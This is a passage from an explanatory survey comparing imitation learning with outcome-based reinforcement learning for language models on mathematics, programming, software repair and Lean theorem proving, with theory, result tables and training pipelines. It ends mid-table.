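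This explanation predicts that practice won't help when judging an answer is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, and the advantage of practice fell to about one percentage point at most. They also scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a reference summary, and practice gave no improvement. Judging by that score requires the reference, and a model that had the reference could copy it.

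These tests support the explanation but don't settle it. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, so other explanations could predict the same result. Some rival explanations did poorly, though. For example, if extra samples mainly made optimization easier, practising on nearly three times as many posts should have helped, but it barely did. In the thesis *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) describes the advantage as a way to trade computation for data. The advantage should disappear with unlimited preference data.

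None of these experiments involved mathematics or code, where the case for practice is stronger in one respect. If a proof checker or an answer key already exists, nobody has to learn the rule for checking answers from demonstrations. Each verdict on a new answer can then add information that the demonstrations lack, so the puzzle about the reward model doesn't arise. But correct answers can still be hard to find, even when the rule for checking them is simple.

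### Good solutions can differ in quality

Demonstrations that include dead ends can teach a model to backtrack, but copying them also teaches it to enter dead ends. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that this kind of variety among demonstrations can put imitation at a disadvantage.

In one analysis, the model has a budget of $H$ tokens and gets a reward of 1 for every token from the point where a correct solution appears. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that reaches a correct solution at token 200 gets a reward of about 800, and one that reaches it at token 600 gets about 400. An imitation method receives $n$ expert solutions. A verifier-based method receives $n$ answers from the starting model with their rewards. It learns to predict the rewards, then trains the policy on those predictions.

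The expert can't be arbitrarily good. Its policy $\pi_e$ must stay close to the starting model $\pi_0$, in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_e(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]\le\kappa$$

on average over questions. Such an expert could be the starting model with its wrong answers removed.

The theorem needs the starting model to have two properties. Heterogeneity measures how much the expected reward depends on the model's choices of token:

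$$V_x=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi_0}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_h)}Q(s_h,a)\Big].$$

Here $s_h$ is the question plus the answer so far, $a$ is the next token, and $Q(s_h,a)$ is the expected reward from there on if the expert finishes the answer. The theorem requires $\sqrt{V_x}$ to grow in proportion to $H$ on a typical question.

Anti-concentration means that the starting model sometimes does clearly better than its own average. For some constant $c>0$, every question must satisfy

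$$\Pr_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[R(y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[R]+\sqrt{\kappa_x V_x}\Big]\ \ge\ c,$$

where $R(y)$ is the total reward and $\kappa_x$ is the distance, on that question, between the starting model and the best allowed expert. The threshold on the left is roughly the highest average that an expert at that distance could reach.

Suppose the model's first token determines whether it finishes at token 200 or token 600, with equal probability, and the expert behaves the same way after that token. The average reward is 600 and $\sqrt{V_x}=200$. With $\kappa_x=0.5$, the threshold is about 741. Half of the answers have rewards above it, so $c$ can be as large as 0.5 for this question.

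If both properties hold, any imitation method can fall short of the best allowed expert by order $H/\sqrt n$. The verifier-based method falls short by at most order $H/(cn)$, leaving out a factor for the complexity of the reward class. With $H=n=10{,}000$ and $c$ treated as a constant, the shortfalls are about 100 and 1. The gap between them, 99, is only about 1% of the maximum reward of 10,000. If $H$ and $n$ grow together, the guaranteed gap grows in tokens but shrinks as a share of the maximum.

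Setlur and colleagues found much larger differences in practice. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on sequences of wrong solutions followed by a correct one. They compared these models with Best-of-N, in which a trained verifier chose among several answers from the starting model. Best-of-N matched SFT's accuracy with about one eighth of the tokens, or with less than one sixth of the training data.

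The advantage depended on heterogeneity, as the theory predicts. Best-of-N was 4.7 percentage points better than SFT on the most heterogeneous problems and 2.6 points better on the middle group, but 2.1 points worse on the least heterogeneous ones. In a smaller experiment where the model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens, reinforcement learning generally beat SFT. SFT again won when heterogeneity was low, and errors in the learned verifier were a major reason.

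The MATH comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because Best-of-N can use a verifier at test time and the SFT model can't. The demonstrations are also unusual because they contain a random number of wrong solutions. A model that copies them faithfully will begin with wrong solutions even on problems it could solve on the first try.

Anti-concentration is also hard to satisfy on difficult problems. For $\kappa=0.5$, about a quarter of the starting model's correct solutions on MATH passed the threshold, so $c$ was roughly a quarter of the success rate. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, $c$ is about 0.0025, and the factor $1/c$ in the guarantee is about 400.

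### Small errors can add up

The oldest argument against imitation comes from work on robots. A car trained to imitate a human driver may drift slightly to one side. Because the human never drifted, the training data don't show how to return to the middle of the road, and the car may drift further.

Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, as long as it is in situations the expert would have reached. After its first mistake, every later step may also be wrong. The expected number of wrong steps can then be as high as

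$$\epsilon\,\big(H+(H-1)+\dots+1\big)=\epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

If the learner could always recover immediately, the total number of wrong steps would be $\epsilon H$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $H=100$ steps, the bounds are about 5 wrong steps without recovery and 0.1 with it.

Even a small chance of error at each token can make a long answer likely to fail. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 400-token proof succeeds 67% of the time and a 4,000-token proof only 1.8% of the time. This calculation assumes that the error rate per token is the same for long and short answers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the rate lower for longer answers.

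The reason is that the SFT loss adds up over the whole answer. A policy that makes a fatal mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each token pays an extra loss of about $H\epsilon$ on every demonstration. Over $n$ demonstrations, this comes to $nH\epsilon$. Maximum likelihood rejects the policy once this total is well above $\log|\Pi|$, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The surviving error per token and the chance of failure on a whole answer are therefore of order

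$$\epsilon\approx\frac{\log|\Pi|}{nH}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H\epsilon\approx\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

Answer length cancels out, so with $\log|\Pi|=10$ and 1,000 demonstrations, the chance of failure is about 1% whether answers are 400 or 4,000 tokens long.

This result requires the demonstrator's policy to be among the candidates. The network must also use the same parameters at every position, as language models do, because with separate parameters $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $H$. The guarantee is simplest when the demonstrator always responds to a given problem in the same way. If the demonstrator varies, the guarantee may be weaker by an amount that depends on how much the reward varies. Setlur and colleagues built their argument about heterogeneity on this result.

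Real models get worse on long texts. In one experiment, Foster and colleagues trained a network to write balanced strings of brackets, and its performance fell with length. They suspect the cause is the network's design, the data or the optimization, rather than a basic limit of predicting one token at a time.

Another likely cause is that the network can't represent the demonstrator's policy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that if the best policy the network can represent has a squared Hellinger distance of $\eta$ from the demonstrator's, SFT may choose one whose squared distance is of order $H\eta$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. With $\eta=0.0001$ and 4,000 tokens, this is about 0.4, ignoring constants. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each token has the same weakness in the worst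 case. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor multiplying $\eta$ constant as $H$ grows, even for a simple class of models.

Outcome-based training can avoid this problem because it scores whole answers and doesn't require the model to match the demonstrator, but the model must still succeed sometimes in order to learn.

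### Which explanations need many correct answers?

Backtracking matters even when each target has only one direct route. In Wei and Kim's graph with $L=1$ and $W=K=3$, the SFT model needs 516 moves on average, compared with 36 for the outcome-trained model. Parallel edges don't create the problem, but they make it worse by giving the SFT model more ways to turn forward again.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it even when only one answer is correct. For example, 1,517 has only one prime factorization. Checking that $37\times41=1{,}517$ takes one multiplication, while finding the factors by trying primes in order takes twelve divisions. Having many correct answers can widen this gap, because an imitator also has to learn the expert's arbitrary choices among them.

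Heterogeneity requires several correct solutions that differ in value. If the expert is always correct and the reward only records correctness, $Q$ is the same for every token the expert might choose, so the expert's heterogeneity is zero even if there are a million correct proofs. Setlur and colleagues' argument therefore applies when shorter solutions are better or when the expert sometimes fails, but not to every task with many answers.

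When a problem has many correct answers, accumulating errors can do less harm. In a proof, a token that differs from the expert's may only change the wording or begin another valid argument. If a model departs from the expert's text with probability 0.1% per token, and nine out of ten departures are harmless, its success rate on a 4,000-token proof is 67%, compared with 1.8% if every departure made the proof wrong.

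## What do direct comparisons on mathematics and code show?

Theory gives each method some advantages, but only experiments can show which ones matter on real tasks. The best-known experiment is in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (RL stands for reinforcement learning), a title that became a slogan in the field. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another.

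### A slogan from a card game and city streets

One task is a card game in which the model gets four cards and must use each value once in an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With an ace, a three and two kings, $10+10+3+1=24$ solves the training version and $13+13-3+1=24$ solves the test version. In the other task, the model follows directions through a city. It turns using commands such as "north" during training and commands such as "left" in the test. The prompt always includes the current rule.

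Chu and colleagues first used some SFT to teach an 11-billion-parameter Llama model the right answer format. They then continued with either more SFT or outcome-based training, using equal computation for both.

| Test under the new rule | Start | More SFT | Outcome-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
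| Navigation, text (single steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (single steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Outcome-based training always helped and SFT always hurt, but the two methods gave the model different practice. Each SFT example was a single ideal answer. In outcome-based training, the model could try each card problem up to five times, with a message from the verifier after every failure, and the test counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt per problem, outcome-based training raised the score under the new rule by only 0.48 points, compared with 2.99 for five attempts and 5.99 for ten.

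Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that contained errors and verifier messages. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself caused the decline. That experiment changed the form of the examples, but it didn't test whether their number or source matters.

The slogan also omits how much outcome-based training depended on SFT. Without the initial SFT, the model wrote long, unstructured answers and every run of outcome-based training failed. Outcome-based training also failed when it started from a model with far too much SFT, and that model's accuracy under the new navigation rule never recovered.

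### Giving SFT as many solutions

GRPO samples several rollouts for each problem, while an ordinary SFT dataset has one solution for each. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues asked how much of the difference between the two methods comes from this.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 17,391 mathematics problems from the collection released with DAPO. GRPO used eight rollouts per problem. They tested on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve benchmarks of what they call general reasoning, including science questions, planning and a Chinese exam. GRPO raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general average from 33.8 to 43.8, although all the training problems were mathematical.

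The SFT data contained one correct solution per problem, either from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the model that GRPO had just produced. Sampling up to 128 times per problem yielded about 15,000 solutions from each source.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | General reasoning without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
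| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 50.3 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the GRPO model's solutions | 51.3 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on a mixture (70% GRPO model, 30% Qwen3-14B) | 51.9 | 40.1 | 44.5 |

SFT matched GRPO on mathematics but not on general reasoning, and SFT on solutions from the stronger model generalized worst. Hou and colleagues suggest that solutions from a model close to the student are easier to learn from, and that some variety from other sources helps.

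The last column, calculated from their scores on each benchmark, suggests that part of what looks like better reasoning may be better formatting. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, so even a model that reasons badly should score about 10% by guessing. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored 1.1%, probably because it failed to give its answers in a form the grading program could read. Without this exam and its close relative, MMLU-Pro+, SFT on the mixture is only 0.2 points behind GRPO.

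Hou and colleagues then matched the amount of data in three steps:

1. They kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during GRPO. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and general reasoning improved over the larger set of 15,000.
2. For each problem, they used as many correct solutions as GRPO had found, about 39,000 in total. General reasoning came close to GRPO's level.
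3. They added about 98,000 wrong rollouts, for about 138,000 in all, so that SFT trained on as many rollouts per problem as GRPO had. This closed the gap.

A mathematics problem that the student can't yet solve may thus be a poor choice for imitation learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, also seeks an explanation in the training data and proposes filtering it. According to Hou and colleagues, the paper argues that GRPO learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard, while SFT learns from every example.

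### Whose solutions closed the gap?

The source of the solutions still mattered after Hou and colleagues had matched the number of rollouts:

| Source of the 138,000 SFT rollouts | General reasoning |
|---|---|
| GRPO model only | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
| 50% GRPO model, 50% Qwen3-14B | 42.9 |
| 10% GRPO model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B only | 36.7 |

GRPO scored 43.8. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher, but the two are effectively tied because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and Hou and colleagues trained each version only once.

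The best mixture took 90% of its data from the GRPO model. To repeat this result, a developer must run outcome-based training, sample from the resulting model, and then run SFT, so the comparison matches computation only for the final stage. SFT on the same number of rollouts from Qwen3-14B alone ended 7.1 points behind GRPO. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on the gains from outcome-based training, including those outside mathematics, but not that SFT could have replaced it.

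On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the source of the rollouts mattered less. GRPO scored 42.5, SFT on the GRPO model's rollouts 42.1, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's rollouts 39.7. The best mixture was half and half, which scored 42.6, so the right proportion seems to depend on the model.

Matching the rollouts also gave SFT more computation. To separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the extra data, Hou and colleagues trained for three passes on the 39,000 correct solutions, and for two, four or eight passes on correspondingly smaller samples of the full set. These runs all used roughly as much computation as one pass over the 138,000 rollouts, but did worse on general reasoning. Training on different solutions to the same problem therefore helped more than repeating one solution.

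It is odd that wrong solutions help, since SFT makes every token in them more probable. Hou and colleagues asked two language models to examine 10,000 wrong rollouts from each source. One judged the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%. They also replaced about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones, and the score went from 43.7 to 43.4. They replaced only a tenth of the wrong rollouts, so this test can't show that wrong solutions are as useful as correct ones in general.

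### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues propose that eight solutions to a problem teach more than a single solution does because a larger sample contains more of the unusual ways to solve problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and merged the labels into a list of 138 methods, such as the pigeonhole principle, completing the square and proof by contradiction. A few methods appear very often, and most appear rarely.

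A method counts as covered if it appears at least 100 times in a dataset. One rollout per problem from the GRPO model covers 101 methods, and eight rollouts per problem cover 132. Some of this increase is automatic, because the threshold stays at 100 while the dataset grows. A method used in 0.5% of solutions appears about 73 times in 14,500 solutions and about 580 times in 116,000, so it becomes covered even though its share hasn't changed.

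A more direct test compared ordinary SFT data with data from which they had removed solutions that used rare methods.

| Uses of rare methods in the test | Without rare methods in training | With them |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all answers | 455 | 550 |
| MMLU-Pro, correct answers | 40 | 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+, all answers | 431 | 589 |
| MMLU-Pro+, correct answers | 21 | 84 |

After seeing rare methods in training, the model used them more often and succeeded with them much more often. This supports the explanation, but the counts don't show how much of the overall improvement comes from rare methods.

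Hou and colleagues also prove a related result for a very small transformer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, and most demonstrations show the same one. Each test prompt contains a clue to one of the $K$ answers, and only that answer counts as correct. If that answer made up at most $1/K$ of the demonstrations for its question, the SFT model gives it a probability of at most 1/2. If it made up at least $1/\log K$, the SFT model is almost always right. Ignoring constants, these thresholds are 1% and 22% for $K=100$. Outcome-based training succeeds for all $K$ answers.

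The theorem's assumptions make exploration easy for outcome-based training. The small transformer starts out equally likely to give any of the correct answers, and its updates use the exact success rate instead of an estimate from sampled rollouts. A real model starts out more likely to use some correct methods than others, and if it never samples a rare method, the verifier can't reward that method.

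### Mathematics scores after training on something else

Training can also damage a model's existing skills. In *Soft-SVeRL* (May 2026), Dash, Clavier and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow detailed instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". Their training prompts contained no mathematics, so the mathematics scores measure how training affected an existing skill.

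The outcome-based version trained for 500 steps with GRPO. A language model with 20 billion parameters checked each answer against a list of requirements, and the reward was the share of requirements it judged to be met. The SFT version trained on answers written by a related model with 120 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Start | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 |
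| MATH500 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 89.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 31.8 | 39.3 |

SFT raised instruction-following scores but lowered mathematics scores, while GRPO raised both. With an exact rule-based verifier instead of the language model, GRPO raised the MATH500 score only to 87.8, so it is safer to conclude that GRPO preserved the model's mathematical ability than that it improved that ability.

Dash and colleagues don't match rollouts or computation across methods, and their SFT answers all come from another model. Hou and colleagues also found that SFT generalized worst when the answers came from another model. SFT on accepted answers from Command R7B itself would show whether the loss comes from the method or from the unfamiliar answers.

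### Should a small model copy a larger one?

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1 compared the two methods on models with 32 billion parameters. A Qwen model trained directly with outcome-based training for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size scored 72.6% after supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions produced with R1's help. DeepSeek did not match the data or computation between the two, and R1 had itself gained much of its skill from outcome-based training. The result showed that copying a strong model can be a better use of effort for a small model than outcome-based training on its own.

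A much later test on programming gave the same ranking. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, started with Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion per token. For SFT, they trained for three passes over 1.2 million solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. For outcome-based training, they ran GRPO on 2,847 problems with a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. They tested on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest that gives partial credit.

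| Training | IOI 2025 score for one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| GRPO only (30 steps) | 24.9% |
| SFT only | 46.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO (39 steps) | 48.5% |

Thirty steps of GRPO produced 30,720 rollouts, while SFT processed 3.6 million solutions, about 117 times as many. But each rollout takes more compute than a ready-made solution, because the model has to write it and the developer has to run it. Ficek and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to their own training budget. They suggest that GRPO added little after SFT because few groups were mixed and because a single verdict had to cover as many as 255,000 tokens.

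The student also gained more from SFT when it started further behind the teacher. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 55.3% on the IOI problems. The small student started at 21.7% and gained 25 points. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a student with 550 billion parameters and earlier reinforcement learning, started at 45.5% and gained 5.2 points, though it trained on fewer solutions. But a student could still outscore the teacher. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of competition problems, the small student scored 70.7% after SFT and the teacher 69.5%.

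*X-Coder* (2026) trained models on artificial programming tasks and also found that most of the improvement came from SFT. Outcome-based training then raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model on version 6 of LiveCodeBench from 53.5 to 55.8, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 59.1 to 63.4. Adding tasks helped SFT more than adding solutions per task. This is compatible with the results of Hou and colleagues, who only added solutions to a fixed set of problems.

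### When there are few demonstrations

The ranking can reverse when the demonstrations cover few problems. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 128 problems, each with a teacher's solution. SFT for up to 50 passes raised the average score by 3.0 points. Outcome-based training on the same problems raised it by 9.0 to 10.5 points. This training used the same teacher solutions as hints, giving the model the beginning of each solution and gradually shortening the hint to nothing.

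Both methods had the same problems and teacher information here, but not equal rollouts. SFT trained repeatedly on one solution to each problem, while outcome-based training kept producing new ones. Hou and colleagues found that repetition is a poor substitute for different solutions. The hints came from demonstrations, so the result also doesn't show what outcome-based training would have achieved without them.

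In *Compete then Collaborate*, Kim (2026) reports that SFT and GRPO had opposite effects on competition programming. The SFT data were solutions by three leading commercial models that had passed hidden tests. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on new competition problems from 5.9% to 2.9%. A thousand steps of GRPO on the same curriculum raised it to 8.8% at the best checkpoint and 7.4% at the end.

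This is weak evidence, because the test had only 68 problems. The student solved four before training, two after SFT, and five or six after GRPO. Kim considers the direction of these changes reliable, but a change of one or two problems could easily be chance. The evidence that SFT hurt performance looks a little stronger on 150 easier problems, where the number solved fell from 115 to 109. The student could already solve most of those, so it had little to gain from more examples.

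### Repairing real software

Unlike competition problems, which are short and self-contained, bugs in large programs take many steps to repair, and two good repairs may change different files. The standard test of bug repair is SWE-bench, which *SERA* (2026) describes as a collection of real problem reports from 12 popular Python projects. The agent, a model that can read files and run commands, must change the code so that the failing tests pass and no other test breaks. SWE-bench Verified is the subset in which people have confirmed that the tasks are solvable and the tests are sound.

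An early comparison, *SWE-RL* (2025), gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the files that needed repair and asked for a single edit. SFT improved the model considerably. Reinforcement learning improved it more, although slightly fewer edits had the right format than after SFT. However, the reward measured how similar an edit was to the programmer's own, so it could penalize a correct repair that looked different. This makes it closer to imitation than a reward based on running tests would be.

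Most later work trains agents with SFT first and outcome-based training afterwards. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed this order, used more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, and reached 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Master* (2026), outcome-based training raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 27.6% to 33.4% and a 32-billion-parameter agent's from 57.8% to 61.4%. These results come from adding outcome-based training after SFT, so they don't show how well it would work alone.

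*SWE-Master* also lists two agents that other teams built from the same model, Qwen3-32B, and the same agent software. The agent trained only with SFT scored 52.6%, and the one trained only with reinforcement learning scored 39.4%. The teams used different data, so the 13-point difference may come more from the data than from the methods.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (October 2026) separates the stages more clearly, because all its outcome-based runs started from the same SFT model. On 270 new problems from SWE-bench Verified, SFT raised the agent's score from 31.9% to 35.2%. GRPO then raised it to 39.6% when the reward covered only correctness, and to 43.0% when the reward also covered how well the agent checked its own work.

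The proportions differed on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, where SFT raised the score from 2.3% to 15.7% and the fuller version of outcome-based training raised it to 20.2%. SFT thus contributed most where the untrained agent almost never succeeded and a verifier therefore had the fewest successes to reward.

SFT gained 3.4 points on new problems from projects in the training data and 3.3 points on problems from other projects. Outcome-based training gained 7.7 and 7.8 points, respectively. Outcome-based training gained more, but both methods generalized to unfamiliar projects, so these results don't fit the slogan either.

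Writing a test for a bug is a related task with many correct answers. A good test fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent succeeded about 22% of the time without teacher examples, 27% with 1,000 of them, 35% with 3,000 and 39% with 5,000. The last 2,000 examples added half as much as the 2,000 before them. Outcome-based training then raised the success rate to 62%, a far larger gain after SFT than Ficek and colleagues saw, or than Sagtani and Garg found on tasks with a single set of correct values. The paper suggests that practice corrected student mistakes that the teacher's examples didn't address.

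### The comparisons side by side

Only one comparison in the table below matches the methods on problems, rollouts and training compute, and its SFT data came from an outcome-trained model. In the others, differences in scores reflect the data and budget as well as the method. Scores are percentages or averages out of 100, except where the table gives gains.

| Study | Model and test | Start | SFT only | Outcome-based only | SFT, then outcome-based | What was equal |
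|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 11B after initial SFT; card game, new rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | – | 15.0 | Computation |
| Hou and colleagues, one solution per problem | Qwen2.5-7B; general reasoning | 33.8 | 34.9 to 40.1 | 43.8 | – | Problems |
| Hou and colleagues, all rollouts | Qwen2.5-7B; general reasoning | 33.8 | 36.7 to 44.4 | 43.8 | – | Problems, rollouts, training computation |
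| Dash and colleagues | Command R7B; MATH500 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 89.6 | – | Starting model |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Qwen 32B; AIME 2024 | – | 72.6 | 47.0 | – | Model size |
| Ficek and colleagues | Nemotron-3-Nano; IOI 2025 | 21.7 | 46.7 | 24.9 | 48.5 | Starting model |
| *Unlocking the Unsolvable* | Qwen3-1.7B; average gain | 0 | +3.0 | +9.0 to +10.5, with hints | – | Problems, teacher solutions |
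| Kim | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B; 68 competition problems | 5.9 | 2.9 | 8.8 at best | – | Curriculum |
| *X-Coder* | 7B model; LiveCodeBench v6 | – | 53.5 | – | 55.8 | Stages in sequence |
| *SWE-Master* | 32B agent; SWE-bench Verified | – | 57.8 | – | 61.4 | Stages in sequence |
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | 270 problems from SWE-bench Verified | 31.9 | 35.2 | – | 39.6 to 43.0 | Stages in sequence |
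| *ExecCritic* | Writing tests for software projects | 22 | 39 | – | 62 | Stages in sequence |

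## What happens in theorem proving, where every proof can be checked?

The experiments on mathematics and code mostly used answer keys or test suites, which check only part of what makes an answer correct. Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so developers of provers, the systems that write such proofs, have an almost perfect verifier. However, they have few human demonstrations.

### What Lean checks

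To prove a theorem in Lean, a user writes the statement. Lean shows it as a goal, together with the facts that the proof may use. The user then enters commands called tactics. A tactic can close a goal or replace it with other goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* explains this with the theorem that, for natural numbers, if $a=b$, then $b=a$. Lean accepts both of these proofs.

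```lean
theorem swap_by_rewriting (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  rw [h]

theorem swap_by_symmetry (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

The goal is `b = a`, and `h` is the assumption `a = b`. The tactic `rw [h]` replaces `a` with `b`, so the goal becomes `b = b`, which Lean closes automatically. The other proof swaps the two sides of `h` to get `b = a`, which is the goal. The proof `exact h` would fail because the sides of `h` are in the wrong order.

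Tactics can be long and complicated programs, and a bug in one could make a bad argument look finished. Lean therefore translates the finished proof into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks the term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having only the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in that logic. The kernel rejects a bad argument whether it comes from a faulty tactic or a language model, so nobody has to trust the software that found the proof.

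Mistakes can still enter through the software around the kernel. The placeholder `sorry` lets a user leave a gap in a proof, and a file can add its own assumptions. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate validator that compares each finished proof with the original statement and rejects placeholders and extra assumptions. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) found invalid proofs that an interface to Lean had accepted, so it checked every proof again as a stand-alone file. Lean's language reference describes a further check that catches tactics written to add theorems without the kernel checking them.

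### Few human proofs, many accepted ones

Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains about 255,000 proofs, a small supply for training a language model. By comparison, Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned a single programming model on 1.2 million solutions. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), which introduced the prover AlphaProof, describes the shortage of human-written data as a constraint on machine learning in formal languages.

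Theorem statements are much easier to produce than proofs, because a language model can translate existing problems into Lean. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind started from about one million problems in ordinary language. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives a figure of 80 million formal training problems, which would be about 80 for each original problem.

Many translations are wrong, but a wrong translation can still be good practice because it is a precise statement, and Lean checks a proof of it as strictly as any other. If the translation is false, the prover can try to prove its negation, as AlphaProof did. The main drawback is wasted effort. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that people examined a sample of unsolved problems from an older collection and found over 80% of them incorrectly formalized.

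A provable theorem also has infinitely many accepted proofs, since a proof stays valid when an unnecessary true fact is added to it.

### Expert iteration, round by round

Some provers can learn mainly from their own attempts. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues built one that solved over 40% more problems than a baseline within the same number of reasoning steps (*Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, 2018). Their prover chose from a limited list of legal moves at each point, so even unguided search could find some proofs. A language model instead writes tactics as free text, and nearly all random text is invalid, so Kripner and Straka consider supervised training a necessary first stage.

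Their system, NanoProof, is an open and much smaller rebuild of AlphaProof's design. Its training shows how the stages fit together:

1. Train a new model on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code.
2. Fine-tune it on 258,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Each example contains the current goals, the tactic that the human proof used next, and the depth of the remaining proof.
3. Pick statements from a collection of 96,967 machine-translated problems.
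4. Search for proofs. The model proposes tactics, Lean runs them, and the search discards the invalid ones. The model also estimates how much work remains after each valid tactic, which helps the search choose where to continue.
5. Store each complete proof, remove unnecessary steps, and train on the stored proofs together with some of the human ones.
6. Return to step 3 with the improved model, and favour theorems that it proves only some of the time.

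Provers that write a whole proof at once can skip the search. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses expert iteration without search, and in each round the prover attempts the problems it has not yet solved.

Small gains compound over the rounds. Suppose a prover has a 1% success rate on each of 1,000 theorems and makes 32 attempts at each. It will prove about 275 of them at least once. If training on those proofs raises its success rate to 5%, it will prove about 806 in the next round. No person has to write any of the proofs, but the prover must have some chance of success at the start.

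After 45 hours in this loop, NanoProof proved an average of 51.3% of the validation problems in MiniF2F, a collection of 488 competition and undergraduate problems. It proved 50.8% of the test problems with 16 attempts at each. Kripner and Straka also tried adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from public projects before step 2, but saw no improvement. This hints that such a prover would benefit little from more human-written Lean code of uneven quality, although they didn't test removing the Mathlib proofs.

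### How the main provers divided the work

According to *Compile to Compress* (2026), early language-model provers learned mostly by fine-tuning on large sets of synthetic proofs. Later ones also used reinforcement learning, with Lean's check of each proof as the reward.

AlphaProof relied heavily on verified attempts. It combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and spent weeks proving or disproving millions of problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. This approach takes a lot of computation. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) cites a 56% score for AlphaProof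 on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, using roughly 500 days on one Google AI chip per problem.

The other main provers began with more fine-tuning. The scores in the table come from different numbers of attempts and slightly different versions of PutnamBench, so they are better evidence of the field's progress than of any one method's value.

| Prover | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Practice against Lean | Score |
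|---|---|---|---|
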